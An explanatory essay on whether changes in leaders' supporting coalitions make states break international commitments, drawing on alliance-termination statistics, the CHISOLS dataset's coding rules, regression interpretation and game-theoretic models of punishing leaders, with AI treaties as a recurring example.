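# Changes in leaders' supporting coalitions and the reliability of international commitments

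## International commitments and how they end

An international commitment is a public promise by one state to others about its future conduct, such as a promise to defend an ally if a third country attacks. Whether or not the commitment is legally binding, a leader makes it on the state's behalf, so it does not lapse just because that leader leaves office. A successor may not keep it, however, so a partner deciding how far to rely on it has to consider who might come next.

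The political scientist Michaela Mattes (2023), in *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, pointed out that cooperation requires a country to take on burdens it would otherwise avoid, like training its troops with foreign forces or shifting its production toward other goods. Those burdens are worthwhile only if the gains continue for years. Threats are weakened in the same way, since a government under sanctions has little reason to give way if it expects the next foreign leader to lift them. Mattes's co-author Brett Ashley Leeds, in Rice University's *Democracies have more consistent foreign policy than nondemocracies*, added that partners have to consider coups as well as elections, since either can bring in a leader who abandons the relationship.

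In 1917 the new Soviet government declared that it was abrogating all of Russia's alliances, but in 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up, the Russian government undertook to continue every Soviet international agreement. Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, used these two cases to explain why they record an alliance as ended after a political upheaval only when the new government explicitly ends it.

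### The old doubt about democracies

For a long time the argument was mainly about democracies. Thucydides reports that the oligarchs who seized Athens in 411 BC told the Spartan king it was more reasonable to deal with them than with "the inconstant commons". Machiavelli thought that republics keep their agreements far better than princes do, though he believed that all other writers disagreed with him. *Democratic States and Commitment in International Relations* (Gaubatz 1996) starts from these two passages.

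Alexis de Tocqueville gave the best-known modern statement of this doubt about democracies in *Democracy in America*, whose first volume appeared in 1835. He wrote that a democracy is unable "to persevere in a design" against serious obstacles and will not wait patiently for results. His main evidence came from the 1790s, when Americans sympathized so strongly with revolutionary France that, in his judgment, only George Washington's character and popularity kept the country out of a war with England.

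In his pages on foreign affairs, Tocqueville complains mostly about democracies' passion and impatience, although writers now usually cite him for the claim that frequent changes of leader make democracies unreliable. He noted that the U.S. Constitution had put foreign policy partly outside voters' control, since treaties needed the approval of two-thirds of the senators present and state legislatures then chose the senators. He also thought monarchies had a succession problem, writing that "a king is not immortal".

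Elections replace leaders often, and a new leader may want something different, so a democracy's promise may hold only until the next vote. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) describe this as a trade-off in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*. The ease of replacing leaders makes them accountable, but it may also make their long-term promises harder to believe.

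Gaubatz described this view to argue against it. He thought that the values and institutions of liberal democracies should help them keep commitments, and he found that military alliances between democracies had lasted longer than both alliances between nondemocracies and mixed ones. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, countered that a long-lived alliance need not mean a reliable ally, because alliances are devices for making intentions believable and states differ in how much they want to formalize a friendship. Part of this dispute is about what counts as keeping a promise, which depends on the kind of promise.

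### Treaties, executive agreements and political commitments

Kirgis (1997), in *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, explained that a treaty under international law is any agreement between states or international organizations that they intend to have international legal effect. In the narrower American usage, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. An executive agreement is a binding international agreement that the president concludes without that vote, as Barack Obama did when he brought the United States into the Paris climate agreement in 2016. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, lists both as ways for the United States to enter into an international agreement. Leeds and Savun draw a similar distinction for other countries. Of the alliances they studied, 76 percent were treaties that required formal ratification, and the others were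 based on less formal documents such as executive agreements and exchanges of diplomatic notes.

There is one prominent treaty on artificial intelligence, the Framework Convention on AI, drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Twenty states, including the United States, have signed it, as has the European Union. But signatories to a treaty of this kind only announce an intention to join, and they must ratify it to be bound. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page lists a single ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three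 by Council of Europe member states.

There is no comparably prominent executive agreement on AI. Much of what governments have promised one another about AI takes the form of political commitments, which are international promises not intended to be legally binding. The US regulation on such commitments, in the online Code of Federal Regulations, gives as its example the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe. An AI example is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to work together on the risks of the most capable AI systems. The United States told the United Nations' International Law Commission that the main benefit of political commitments is flexibility, since they let states record a shared understanding with very little procedure.

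### How commitments end

Military alliances are the best documented commitments. Leeds and Savun studied 304 two-member alliances formed between 1816 and 1989, following each to the end of 2001. They excluded pure nonaggression pacts, which require no active cooperation, and counted a substantially amended alliance as a new one.

| How the alliance ended | Number | Share | Average length in years |
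|---|---|---|---|
| Violation of its terms | 105 | 34% | 8.8 |
| Renegotiation | 75 | 25% | 14.3 |
| Fulfillment | 47 | 16% | 7.9 |
| A member lost its independence | 33 | 11% | 11.2 |
| Still in force, or replaced on the same main terms | 44 | 15% | not counted |

Violation covers both the breach of a major provision and abrogation, which means ending a commitment early and in breach of its terms. Renegotiation counts only if the members changed their obligations to each other in the event of a war or crisis, for instance by replacing a duty to defend with a duty to consult. Fulfillment includes alliances whose purpose had passed, and even those that a disenchanted member let expire on schedule and declined to renew.

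A single event can end different alliances in different ways. When Germany annexed Austria in 1938, it violated its alliance with Austria, and Leeds and Savun record that alliance as broken. Austria's alliance with Italy and Hungary ended without a violation by Austria, because no Austrian government remained to carry it out.

Of the 260 alliances that ended, 105, or about two in five, ended in violation, so counting every ending as a violation would badly overstate bad faith. An alliance's length is also a poor measure of reliability. The alliances that members fulfilled were on average shorter than the ones they broke, and a measure based on length would rate a five-year pact honored to its last day below a pact that one side betrayed in its ninth year. Leeds and Savun pointed out that this is a real problem for Gaubatz's evidence. They tested violation directly and also found democracies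 more reliable, so his conclusion may well have been right even though his measure was poor.

An alliance has terms that a member can breach, and 70 percent of the alliances in this sample also specified how long they would last or how a member could end them. Many political commitments have nothing so definite, and they can fail in ways that the categories for alliances do not capture. Leeds and Savun largely treat an alliance as continuing if its members affirm that it is in force. Kenya took no active part when its ally Ethiopia fought Somalia in 1977 and 1978, but Kenya and Ethiopia reaffirmed their defense pact afterward, so the pact counts as unbroken. That rule seems sensible for alliances, but it would miss most of the ways a promise to fund joint research can fail.

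A government downgrades a commitment when it keeps the commitment in name but cuts its content, staff or funding. German defense spending is close to an example. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the chancellor announced that Germany would raise its defense budget to 2 percent of national output, as the United States had long demanded. By September 2023, Mattes observed, the government had retreated from the plan to commit that share every year. Nobody had denounced an agreement, so a record of abrogations would not include this retreat.

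Refusing to join a new commitment breaks no obligation, because states are bound only by what they consent to. For the United States, an international agreement enters into force only after the president has ratified it or otherwise formally consented (Congressional Research Service 2026). In January 2017 Donald Trump pulled out of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that the Obama administration had signed. Congress had never approved the agreement and it was not in force, so there was no obligation yet to break, though commentators often list the withdrawal among his broken commitments. A refusal can still reveal a sharp change of policy and annoy partners who spent years negotiating, but it is poor evidence about whether a country keeps the promises it has made.

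### The central finding

A coalition change occurs when a leader is replaced by one who depends on different social groups for power. Leeds and colleagues studied two-member alliances between 1919 and 2001 and found that nondemocracies were more likely to abrogate an alliance early if a coalition change had occurred. They found no such effect in democracies. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, later reported that democracies were also steadier in United Nations voting and economic sanctions, but not in trade, where a coalition change made a policy shift more likely in both kinds of state.

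### Reading the statistics

These results come from regressions, which estimate how an outcome varies with one factor while holding the other measured factors fixed. The estimate for each factor is called its coefficient. It is positive if the outcome becomes more likely as the factor increases and negative if the outcome becomes less likely. The interpretation of a coefficient's size depends on the model.

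Leeds and Savun modeled the hazard of an alliance ending, which is roughly the risk that an alliance that has survived so far will end in the next short period. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient in their model gives the factor that multiplies the hazard. For example, the coefficient for a marked change in a member's political institutions is 0.428, and *e* to the power 0.428 is about 1.53, so such a change was associated with a 53 percent higher hazard that the members would break or renegotiate the alliance. The hazard can still be low after such an increase. If 4 in 100 alliances would otherwise have ended this way in a given year, the number rises to about 6.

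A coefficient's standard error measures how far the estimate would typically stray by chance. By convention, researchers call a result significant if an estimate that far from zero would turn up less than one time in twenty when the true effect was zero. This usually requires a coefficient about twice its standard error. The coefficient of 0.428 has a standard error of 0.190, so it is significant. For renegotiation alone, the same factor has a coefficient of 0.143 and a standard error of 0.284, so it is not. The data leave open whether institutional change affects renegotiation, because the usual margin of error around that estimate runs from a hazard about a third lower to one twice as high. A finding of "no effect" in democracies deserves the same caution. A significant coefficient may still be small or reflect an unmeasured cause.

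The claim about coalition change has a further complication, because it says that one factor matters differently depending on another. Regressions handle this with an interaction, an extra term that multiplies the two factors. Let *C* be 1 after a coalition change and 0 otherwise, and let *D* be 1 for a democracy and 0 for a nondemocracy. The model then contains

*b*₁*C* + *b*₂*D* + *b*₃(*C* × *D*)

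In a nondemocracy *D* is 0, so a coalition change adds *b*₁. In a democracy it adds *b*₁ + *b*₃. If, for example, *b*₁ were 0.5 and *b*₃ were −0.5, a coalition change would raise the hazard by about 65 percent in nondemocracies and leave it unchanged in democracies. Reading *b*₁ alone as the overall effect would therefore be a mistake. Whether the effect differs between the two kinds of state depends on *b*₃. An effect can be significant in nondemocracies and insignificant in democracies even when the data are too limited to show that the two effects differ.

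## What counts as a change in a leader's supporting coalition

To test whether coalition changes lead to broken promises, researchers need a list of those changes compiled without regard to whether the promises were kept. Leeds and Mattes compiled one with Naoko Matsumura, called CHISOLS ("Change in Source of Leader Support"). Rice University's *New data provides insight into foreign-policy changes during leadership transition* (2016) reports that the first release covered 2,412 leaders in 169 countries, including every country with more than 500,000 people, from 1919 to 2008. The fifth version extends to 2018.

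The Quality of Government Institute (QoG) in Sweden redistributes the data, and its *Number of SOLS changes in the year* defines the relevant groups as those whose support allows a leader to keep and use power. These groups are parts of society, such as industrial workers, landowners or army officers. A supporting coalition therefore differs from a coalition government, in which several parties share the cabinet, although the parties in a cabinet often suggest which groups support it.

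### The coding rules

Coders cannot directly observe who keeps each leader in power, so they infer it from political institutions. They first classify a country's regime by type and then apply the rule for that type.

| Type of regime | When a new leader counts as a coalition change | Example of a new leader without a coalition change |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | A different party takes the leader's office | Britain 1990, Thatcher to Major |
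| Single-party | Never, while the regime lasts | Tanzania 1985, Nyerere to Mwinyi |
| Military | Never, while the regime lasts | Brazil 1974, Médici to Geisel |
| Personalist (power rests on one ruler's own following) | Always, unless the old ruler designated the successor | Haiti 1971, François Duvalier to his son |
| Monarchy | Never, within one dynasty | Morocco 1999, Hassan II to Mohammed VI |

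The reasoning is that an institution usually has a fairly stable following. Any general who leads a junta needs the support of the officer corps, and any Conservative who leads Britain needs Conservative voters. But this is an inference about the groups. Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Behind the Throne* that CHISOLS records changes in leaders' coalitions without directly recording who belongs to them.

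CHISOLS takes the identity of each leader from Archigos, a database of the people who effectively ruled each country. The effective ruler often holds the highest office, but Archigos lists Deng Xiaoping as China's leader until his death in 1997, years after he gave up his last major post. According to QoG's *Change in Source of Leader Support*, coders date a transition to the day the new leader assumes power. An American coalition change is therefore dated to January, although voters decide it in November.

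The main count includes a coalition change only if the new coalition stays in power for more than 30 days in a row. In April 2002, Pedro Carmona, the head of Venezuela's main business federation, replaced Hugo Chávez for two days before Chávez returned. Carmona clearly depended on different groups, but he had no time to run a foreign policy, and counting him would add two coalition changes to a year in which Chávez governed almost the whole time.

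The count also leaves out changes that the CHISOLS manual classes as "minor". QoG uses the word without defining it. A zero in this variable can mean either that the supporting coalition stayed the same or that coders judged a change to be minor.

Coders ignore what a new leader does in office when they decide whether the supporting coalition has changed. If they recorded a coalition change whenever foreign policy shifted sharply, coalition changes and policy changes would be correlated by definition, and the statistics would support the theory whether or not it was true. Giorgia Meloni, for example, became Italy's prime minister in 2022 as leader of a party that had opposed the previous government, so her arrival counts as a coalition change under the party rule. Many observers expected her to move away from the European Union and toward Russia, but Mattes observed a year later that her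 policies were very similar to her predecessor's. Her arrival must still be coded as a coalition change, because excluding such cases would prevent the data from ever contradicting the theory.

### How often supporting coalitions change

Researchers count in country-years (one country observed for one year). The figures below cover 1946 to 2008. The last column is calculated from the others.

| | Country-years | Share with a new leader | Share of those with a coalition change | Coalition changes as a share of all country-years |
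|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 2,731 | 21% | 61% (346) | 12.7% |
| Nondemocracies | 4,169 | 11% | 45% (197) | 4.7% |

The supporting coalition stays the same in about four in ten of the democratic years with a new leader and in more than half of the nondemocratic ones. If only coalition changes matter, a study that treats every new leader alike will underestimate the effect of those changes.

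Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura (2016), in *Measuring change in source of leader support*, reported that coalition changes are more common in democracies. On the figures above, a democracy has one about every eight years and a nondemocracy about every twenty-one. A partner's total risk from coalition changes depends on how often they happen and how much damage each one does, so the two kinds of state would be equally risky if a change in a nondemocracy did about 2.7 times as much damage as one in a democracy. Tocqueville's successors were therefore right that democracies change hands more often but, if the central finding is correct, wrong about how those changes affect commitments.

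The data include 346 coalition changes in democracies, so the weak results for democracies are probably not due to too few changes, though they could still be due to too few broken commitments.

Coders agreed in 93.4 percent of the years with a change of leader. Simple rules should produce such good agreement, because it is usually easy to establish which party a prime minister belongs to. However, agreement between coders does not show whether a leader's party is a good guide to the social groups that support the leader.

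Knutsen and colleagues took a more direct approach and asked roughly 1,000 country experts which of fourteen social groups supported each regime, but the experts often disagreed. For example, they split evenly on whether the military was part of the coalition supporting Saudi Arabia's regime in 1997. There seems to be a trade-off between asking a question that coders can answer consistently and asking the one that the theory is about.

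### Recent changes of leader

CHISOLS stops in 2018, so it has no official codings for the governments that have made most of the commitments on AI. The table applies the CHISOLS party rule to six changes of leader between July 2024 and October 2025. All six countries are democracies.

| Country | New leader took office | Outgoing leader | New leader | Coalition change under the party rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
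| Britain | July 5, 2024 | Rishi Sunak, Conservative | Keir Starmer, Labour | Yes |
| United States | January 20, 2025 | Joe Biden, Democrat | Donald Trump, Republican | Yes |
| Canada | March 14, 2025 | Justin Trudeau, Liberal | Mark Carney, Liberal | No |
| Germany | May 6, 2025 | Olaf Scholz, Social Democrat | Friedrich Merz, Christian Democrat | Yes |
| South Korea | June 4, 2025 | Yoon Suk Yeol, People Power Party | Lee Jae-myung, Democratic Party | Yes |
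| Japan | October 21, 2025 | Shigeru Ishiba, Liberal Democrat | Sanae Takaichi, Liberal Democrat | No |

Britain, the United States and Canada are straightforward cases. South Korea is slightly harder because parliament suspended Yoon in December 2024 and three members of his cabinet then served as acting president. One held the post for almost three months, so the 30-day rule would not exclude him. But all three came from Yoon's government, so the coalition change dates from Lee's inauguration in June.

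Under the same rule, there is no coalition change when a governing party replaces its own leader between elections, even if it forces the old leader out.

### Parties that stay in government

The codings for Germany and Japan are much less convincing. Under the party rule, Germany had a coalition change in 2021 and another in 2025, although the Social Democrats have been in every German government since the end of 2013, under Angela Merkel, Scholz and Merz. They lost the chancellor's office in 2025 but stayed in government as junior partner to Merz's Christian Democrats.

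Mattes, however, said that she and Leeds would have expected little change when Scholz replaced Merkel in 2021, because the Social Democrats had already been part of Merkel's government and the two leaders' sources of support overlapped. Her reasoning is closer to the definition than the party rule is, and it applies equally to 2025. Germany's "yes" is the least certain entry in the table, and the change there may be the sort of partial change that the manual's "minor" category is meant for.

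Japan has the opposite problem, because the party rule counts no change where the definition points to what looks like at least some change. Takaichi and Ishiba both belong to the Liberal Democratic Party, but the party's partner changed. Komeito, whose votes come largely from the lay Buddhist movement Soka Gakkai, ended an alliance that dated from 1999, and Takaichi took office with the backing of the Japan Innovation Party, which is strongest around Osaka. The supporting coalition thus lost an organized religious movement that had helped to elect Liberal Democrats.

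Successive leaders can also share supporters when no party from the old government remains in the new one. Biden's arrival in 2021 counts as a coalition change, yet he kept much of Trump's trade policy. Mattes attributed this partly to both men competing for blue-collar workers.

CHISOLS codes a change in a leader's supporting coalition as either happening or not, but coalitions can differ by degree. If many coalition changes in democracies are partial, as in Germany, their average effect will be smaller than the effect of replacing a leader's supporters altogether. The weak results for democracies show that a change in the leader's party has usually had little effect on foreign commitments, but they are not good evidence that a democracy would keep its promises after a complete change of supporters, which may be rare.

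### Supporters who change while the party or leader stays

A party can gain a new group of supporters without changing its name. Before the 2024 election, several prominent technology investors endorsed Trump, including Marc Andreessen, who had backed Hillary Clinton in 2016. These investors have a stake in AI policy, so it would be useful to know whether they count as part of Trump's supporting coalition.

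The CHISOLS coding does not capture the move of some technology investors from the Democrats to Trump. It records a change for the United States in 2025 because a Republican replaced a Democrat, and it would have done so even if every technology investor had stayed with the Democrats. If Trump had won in 2020 and attracted the same investors during a second consecutive term, it would have recorded no change because the leader would have stayed the same.

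The investors may not meet the definition anyway. They have few votes and offer mainly money and influence. Knutsen and colleagues count a group as supporting a regime only if it backs the regime and its withdrawal would substantially raise the chance of the regime losing power. They accept financial resources as one way to have that effect. Applied to Trump, the test would be whether his hold on power would be noticeably weaker without the investors, and nobody can say with much confidence. The experts' fourteen categories also put business elites in a single group, so a shift from oil companies to software investors would not appear there either.

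The party label is probably least informative where one person dominates the party. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Personalist ruling parties in democracies*, measured how far ruling parties serve to advance their leaders' careers, with the leader having more control over the party than other senior figures. Such a leader has more freedom to court new groups and drop old ones under the same party name.

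In nondemocracies, a ruler may stay in power for decades while the regime's supporters change. Saddam Hussein's regime at first relied on most of Iraq's Sunni tribes, but its base shrank until it depended mainly on people from his home town of Tikrit. Knutsen and colleagues used this case to illustrate a limit of their data. The category "ethnic or racial groups" applies to Iraq throughout, although their separate measure of coalition size could capture the shrinking base. CHISOLS does not record such shifts, because it counts a coalition change only when there is a new leader.

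Other datasets would not fill these gaps for the six democracies above. For democracies, Knutsen and colleagues wanted to know who upholds the democratic system, and those groups would hardly differ between Biden and Trump. The Political Settlements Dataset, which they describe as the closest to theirs, covers the groups behind leaders, but only in 42 countries in the Global South. The leader's party is a crude measure for comparing rich democracies over time, but it has no obvious replacement.

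### Factions inside China's ruling party

Under CHISOLS's rule for single-party regimes, a succession within China's Communist Party does not count as a coalition change as long as the party's regime lasts. The online appendix to *Hazards or Hassles* (2014), a study of whether sanctions drive leaders from office, criticizes this feature of CHISOLS. If one general pushes out a rival and the junta survives, CHISOLS records no change, so it may understate how often autocrats lose their support.

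*Hazards or Hassles* instead classifies new leaders by their relationship to the outgoing leader. A protégé, a relative on good terms or an ally from the same party is an heir. A rival is a challenger, even if they come from another faction of the same party. This would probably change the result for Japan, since Takaichi had lost the 2024 party leadership contest to Ishiba before she succeeded him.

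The appendix lists four Chinese successions between 1976 and 2003, from Mao Zedong to Hua Guofeng, then to Deng Xiaoping, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, and classes all four as handovers to an heir. That label is hard to accept for Deng, who had been purged in Mao's last year and outmaneuvered Hua, Mao's chosen successor, before opening the economy to foreign trade and investment. His rise was at least a change of faction with large consequences abroad, even if it was not a change in the groups behind the leader. The expert survey would also have trouble detecting it, because it puts party elites in a single category.

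Knutsen and colleagues found that the groups supporting a regime differ substantially more between regimes than over the life of a single regime, which suggests that treating a lasting regime as a lasting coalition is a reasonable approximation. But their categories are broad, which makes any regime's support look steadier than it is.

Missed changes of this kind are counted as same-coalition turnovers, the group with which researchers compare recorded coalition changes. If a hidden change of faction also makes a government more likely to break its promises, the comparison group contains too many broken promises, and the effect of coalition change in nondemocracies is larger than the published estimates. The absence of recorded coalition changes in China should also give its partners little reassurance, because the rule would record none however fierce the struggle over the succession.

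## Why a new coalition should change foreign policy, and why democracy should restrain it

It is only worth recording who supports a leader if those supporters affect what the leader does abroad. Leeds and Mattes's reasons for thinking that they do come down to four steps:

1. Leaders want to stay in power.
2. To stay in power, they serve the groups whose backing keeps them there.
3. Those groups want different things from foreign policy.
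4. A leader who depends on different groups from the last one is therefore under pressure to change foreign policy.

All four steps also apply to democracies. Leeds and Mattes expect democracies to be steadier because successive democratic leaders tend to share supporters and because these leaders need others' consent to change policy.

### Why leaders would serve their supporters

The best-known account of how leaders keep power is selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the smallest group of them whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is roughly the electorate, and the winning coalition is around half of those who vote. In a junta, the winning coalition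 may be a few dozen officers.

The size of the winning coalition affects how a leader keeps its support. A general can reward a few dozen officers individually with money, promotions or import licenses. An elected leader cannot do that for 40 million voters and so has to rely more on policies that benefit many people at once. Foreign policy can provide either kind of reward. An alliance that supplies the army with weapons is valuable to a ruler who depends on officers, but much less valuable to a successor who depends on merchants or clergy.

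One objection is that leaders act on conviction as well as ambition. Mikhail Gorbachev rose through the same Communist Party as his predecessors, so under the CHISOLS rule for single-party regimes, his arrival in 1985 was a change of leader but not of supporting coalition. Yet by the end of 1989 he had withdrawn Soviet troops from Afghanistan, agreed with the United States to scrap a whole class of missiles and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

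Leeds and Mattes can accept cases like this, since their claim is about what usually happens. Parties tend to choose leaders who think as they do, so leaders' beliefs alone could produce more change after a new coalition takes power than after a turnover within the same coalition. When policy shifts under a new party, it is therefore hard to know whether its supporters pressed for the shift or its leader simply had different beliefs. The distinction may not matter much to a partner forecasting the next government's behavior. It matters more when the leader is a president in a final term, who has less reason to please supporters but may still hold the same beliefs.

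### Supporters who follow their leader

Supporters may also take their opinions from the leader. Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate tested this with surveys about the Paris climate agreement (*When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, Good Authority, 2026). In early January 2025, before Trump's second inauguration, they randomly assigned Americans to read expert projections that the United States would probably leave the agreement, would probably stay, or might do either. Support for the agreement was lower among people who read that the United States would probably leave, especially among Republicans.

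Trump announced the withdrawal on January 20. When the researchers recontacted some of the same people over the following weeks, the share of Republicans who supported the agreement had fallen by 9.3 percentage points. This second comparison had no control group, so other events around the inauguration could explain part of the fall. The randomized comparison, however, found an effect in the same direction.

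In Argentina, the researchers randomly assigned people to be told about a possible Argentine withdrawal, the American exit, or only background on the agreement. News of a possible Argentine withdrawal lowered support for the agreement, while news of the American exit had no meaningful effect. People seem to take such cues mainly from their own government.

These results complicate the argument because they suggest that some of the support for leaving an agreement appears only after the leader has decided to leave. However, the American respondents hardly changed their beliefs about climate change itself. A leader can probably change supporters' minds about an agreement few of them had considered, but this should be harder on an issue they already care about. Organized supporters, such as an oil company or an officer corps, presumably also know their own interests better than the average survey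 respondent.

### Whether supporters care about foreign policy

Most voters pay little attention to most international commitments, and a leader gains nothing by changing a policy that no supporter has noticed. Mattes accepts that some issues attract more attention than others. Trade deals have clear winners and losers, while votes in the United Nations General Assembly are much less prominent. This fits the finding that trade is the area where coalition changes are associated with policy shifts even in democracies. But she and Leeds also found that coalition changes were associated with shifts in UN voting, so the effect does not seem to require wide public attention.

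One likely reason is that a policy can matter greatly to a small part of a coalition and hardly at all to the rest. Trump reimposed some of the sanctions on Cuba that Obama had lifted. Most Americans had no strong view on them, but many Cuban Americans in Florida did, and Florida was then a closely contested state. Broader groups of voters may sometimes care too. Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024) concluded that international climate commitments could affect how people vote. If nobody in the new coalition cares about a commitment, though, the argument gives no reason to expect the new leader to drop it.

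### Ukraine, Iran and Kyrgyzstan

Ukraine in 2010 shows the mechanism most clearly. Viktor Yushchenko, who wanted to join NATO, drew his votes mainly from the west and center. His successor, Viktor Yanukovych, won in the east and south, where more people spoke Russian and heavy industry depended on Russian gas. Within two months of taking office, Yanukovych extended the Russian navy's lease in Sevastopol by 25 years in return for cheaper gas, which directly helped the regions that had elected him. Parliament ratified the deal within a week and dropped the goal of NATO membership that July. Ukraine was then a fragile democracy, so democratic institutions do not always prevent a sharp change in foreign policy. But Yanukovych dropped a goal rather than breaking an agreement, and Ukraine continued to cooperate with NATO.

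Mahmoud Ahmadinejad succeeded the reformist Mohammad Khatami as president of Iran in 2005, with the support of many poorer voters and of people in the Revolutionary Guards. Iran had promised Britain, France and Germany in November 2004 that it would suspend its work on uranium enrichment. It resumed part of that work within days of Ahmadinejad taking office, and enrichment itself early in 2006. The timing fits the argument that a new coalition changes foreign policy, but the decision to resume came before Khatami left, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had the final say under both presidents.

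The link is weakest in Kyrgyzstan. In March 2005, protests that began in the south drove out Askar Akayev, a northerner, and brought Kurmanbek Bakiyev, a southerner, to power. Bakiyev demanded much more rent for the American air base at Manas. In 2009 he announced that it would close, then let it stay for more than three times the previous rent. It isn't obvious why southerners would want a different policy on an American base, and the dispute looks at least as much like an effort to raise money as a result of the change in coalition.

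Pressure to change policy may also produce little more than speeches. According to the United Nations University (2026), some politicians find that talk of leaving an international organization appeals to certain voters, but most threats to leave have not been carried out. When policy does change after a shift in coalition, the shift is sometimes not the reason. Mattes expected Biden to be harder on Russia than Trump had been, but she attributed the extent of the change to Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

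### Overlapping coalitions

A leader who needs many supporters is likely to share some of them with the next leader. Mattes put the support a leader needs at 50 percent of the vote in the United States and only 5 percent of the population in an oligarchy.

Suppose a selectorate consists of twenty groups of equal size, and each leader's supporters are a random selection of those groups. A leader who needs half the selectorate has ten groups, and on average five of them, or 50 percent, will also support the next leader. A leader who needs 5 percent has one group, and the chance that it will also support the next leader is 5 percent. The chance of a complete change of supporters differs even more, from about 1 in 185,000 with ten groups to 95 percent with one.

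Leaders do not draw their supporters at random. Many autocrats hand power to an heir with the same supporters, so the overlap is often far higher than 5 percent. In a two-party democracy it can be far lower than 50 percent, because most people keep voting for the same party. Suppose that out of 100 voters, 46 always choose one party, 46 always choose the other and 8 switch between them. If those 8 move from the governing party to the opposition, the opposition wins by 54 votes to 46, but only 8 of the new leader's 54 voters, or about 15 percent, also supported the old one.

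But those 8 voters decide both elections, so both leaders have a strong reason to please them. Mattes similarly says that large coalitions draw leaders toward the median voter, the person in the middle when voters are ordered by their political views. In a two-party system, I expect this pull toward the middle to matter more than the number of supporters two leaders share. It depends on having enough voters in the middle whom both parties can win, which polarization makes less likely.

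### Executive constraint

Executive constraint is how much a leader needs the consent of a legislature, court or coalition partner to change policy. In his first term, Trump wanted to lift sanctions on Russia, but Congress did not let him. In South Africa, a court ruled that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the country is still a member. This case shows that a court can protect a commitment, but not whether it can do so against a new coalition, because the same party governed South Africa throughout.

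Mattes also counts the bureaucracy as a restraint. Officials may be unable to refuse an order, but they can delay it. After becoming president of the Philippines in 2016, Rodrigo Duterte announced that he would move the country away from the United States and closer to China. Mattes noted that this did not really happen, partly because the American alliance was deeply ingrained in how the bureaucracy worked.

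Alliances often need the legislature's approval, while the executive alone decides how to vote at the United Nations. If constraints on the executive were the only thing keeping democracies' foreign policy steady, their UN votes should shift more than their alliances after a coalition change. Leeds and Mattes found democracies steadier than nondemocracies in both areas, which suggests that overlapping coalitions also help keep policy steady.

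These restraints may help less in a crisis. In *Same as the Old Boss?*, the political scientist Amanda Licht and her co-authors argue that new leaders have a reason to bluff about how far they would go in a dispute, which makes war more likely. They expect the risk to be especially high when a new democratic leader has no connection to the predecessor's supporting coalition. So a coalition change in a democracy might leave its alliances intact but make its disputes more dangerous. Licht told Binghamton University that the possibility that a change of democratic leader might rarely matter abroad is "a pretty upsetting thing to think about" for citizens who want their votes to affect policy.

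### Punishing the leader

The main rival explanation is about how other countries treat a new leader. McGillivray and Smith argued in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (2000) that when a leader breaks a promise, partners can stop cooperating with that leader and start again once someone else takes office. They later applied the idea to government debt, trade, sanctions and international crises in *Punishing the Prince*.

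Their example is Jordan. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because King Hussein had refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When he died in February 1999, they quickly offered his son Abdullah money and trade, although Abdullah changed few policies, if any. Under the CHISOLS rule for monarchies, his succession was not a coalition change either. Relations improved because the Gulf states were willing to start afresh with a new king.

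McGillivray and Smith modeled this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating in any single round but both do better if they keep cooperating. In their numerical example, each country gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 2 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. The discount factor *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, measures patience. A reward in the next round is worth *δ* times the same reward now.

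Suppose first that partners punish the whole country by never cooperating with it again. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − *δ*). Cheating is worth 4 now and 2 in every later round, or 4 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation is at least as good only if *δ* is 1/2 or more.

Now suppose that partners punish only the leader who cheated. The citizens can restore cooperation by replacing that leader at a one-time cost *K*. This raises their payoff from 2 to 3 in every later round, so it is worthwhile if

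*K* ≤ *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

With *δ* at 0.9, they would accept a loss of up to 9. Voting a leader out involves a fairly small loss, but removing a dictator may require a revolt, which involves a far larger one. In that case, the dictator stays in power and the punishment continues.

A leader whom citizens can easily remove has more to lose by cheating. Let *V* be the value of holding office for one round. Cooperating is worth (3 + *V*)/(1 − *δ*) to the leader. Cheating is worth 4 + *V* now, but the citizens then remove the leader, who gets only the ordinary benefit of 3 in later rounds. Cooperation is at least as good if

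*δ* ≥ 1/(1 + *V*)

If *V* is 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09, so even a very impatient leader would keep the promise. This requires both countries' leaders to be easy to remove. If either is not, the threshold goes back to 1/2.

In the model, voters might also remove a leader for breaking an agreement they wanted to break, because a new leader lets the country resume cooperation. But McGillivray and Smith assume that everyone within a country has the same preferences about the outcome, which leaves out the conflict between social groups that Leeds and Mattes think drives policy change.

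A Hoover Institution essay, based on joint research with McGillivray, recommends aiming policy at individual leaders because doing so encourages citizens to depose a hostile leader and discourages other leaders from opposing the United States. Both effects require partners to forgive the country once the leader is gone.

### Evidence that would separate the two theories

The two theories differ on other points, but both imply that a change of leader should matter more in nondemocracies, so finding a larger effect there does not show which one is right.

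| | Coalition change | Punishing the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Whose policy changes first | The country with the new leader | Its partners |
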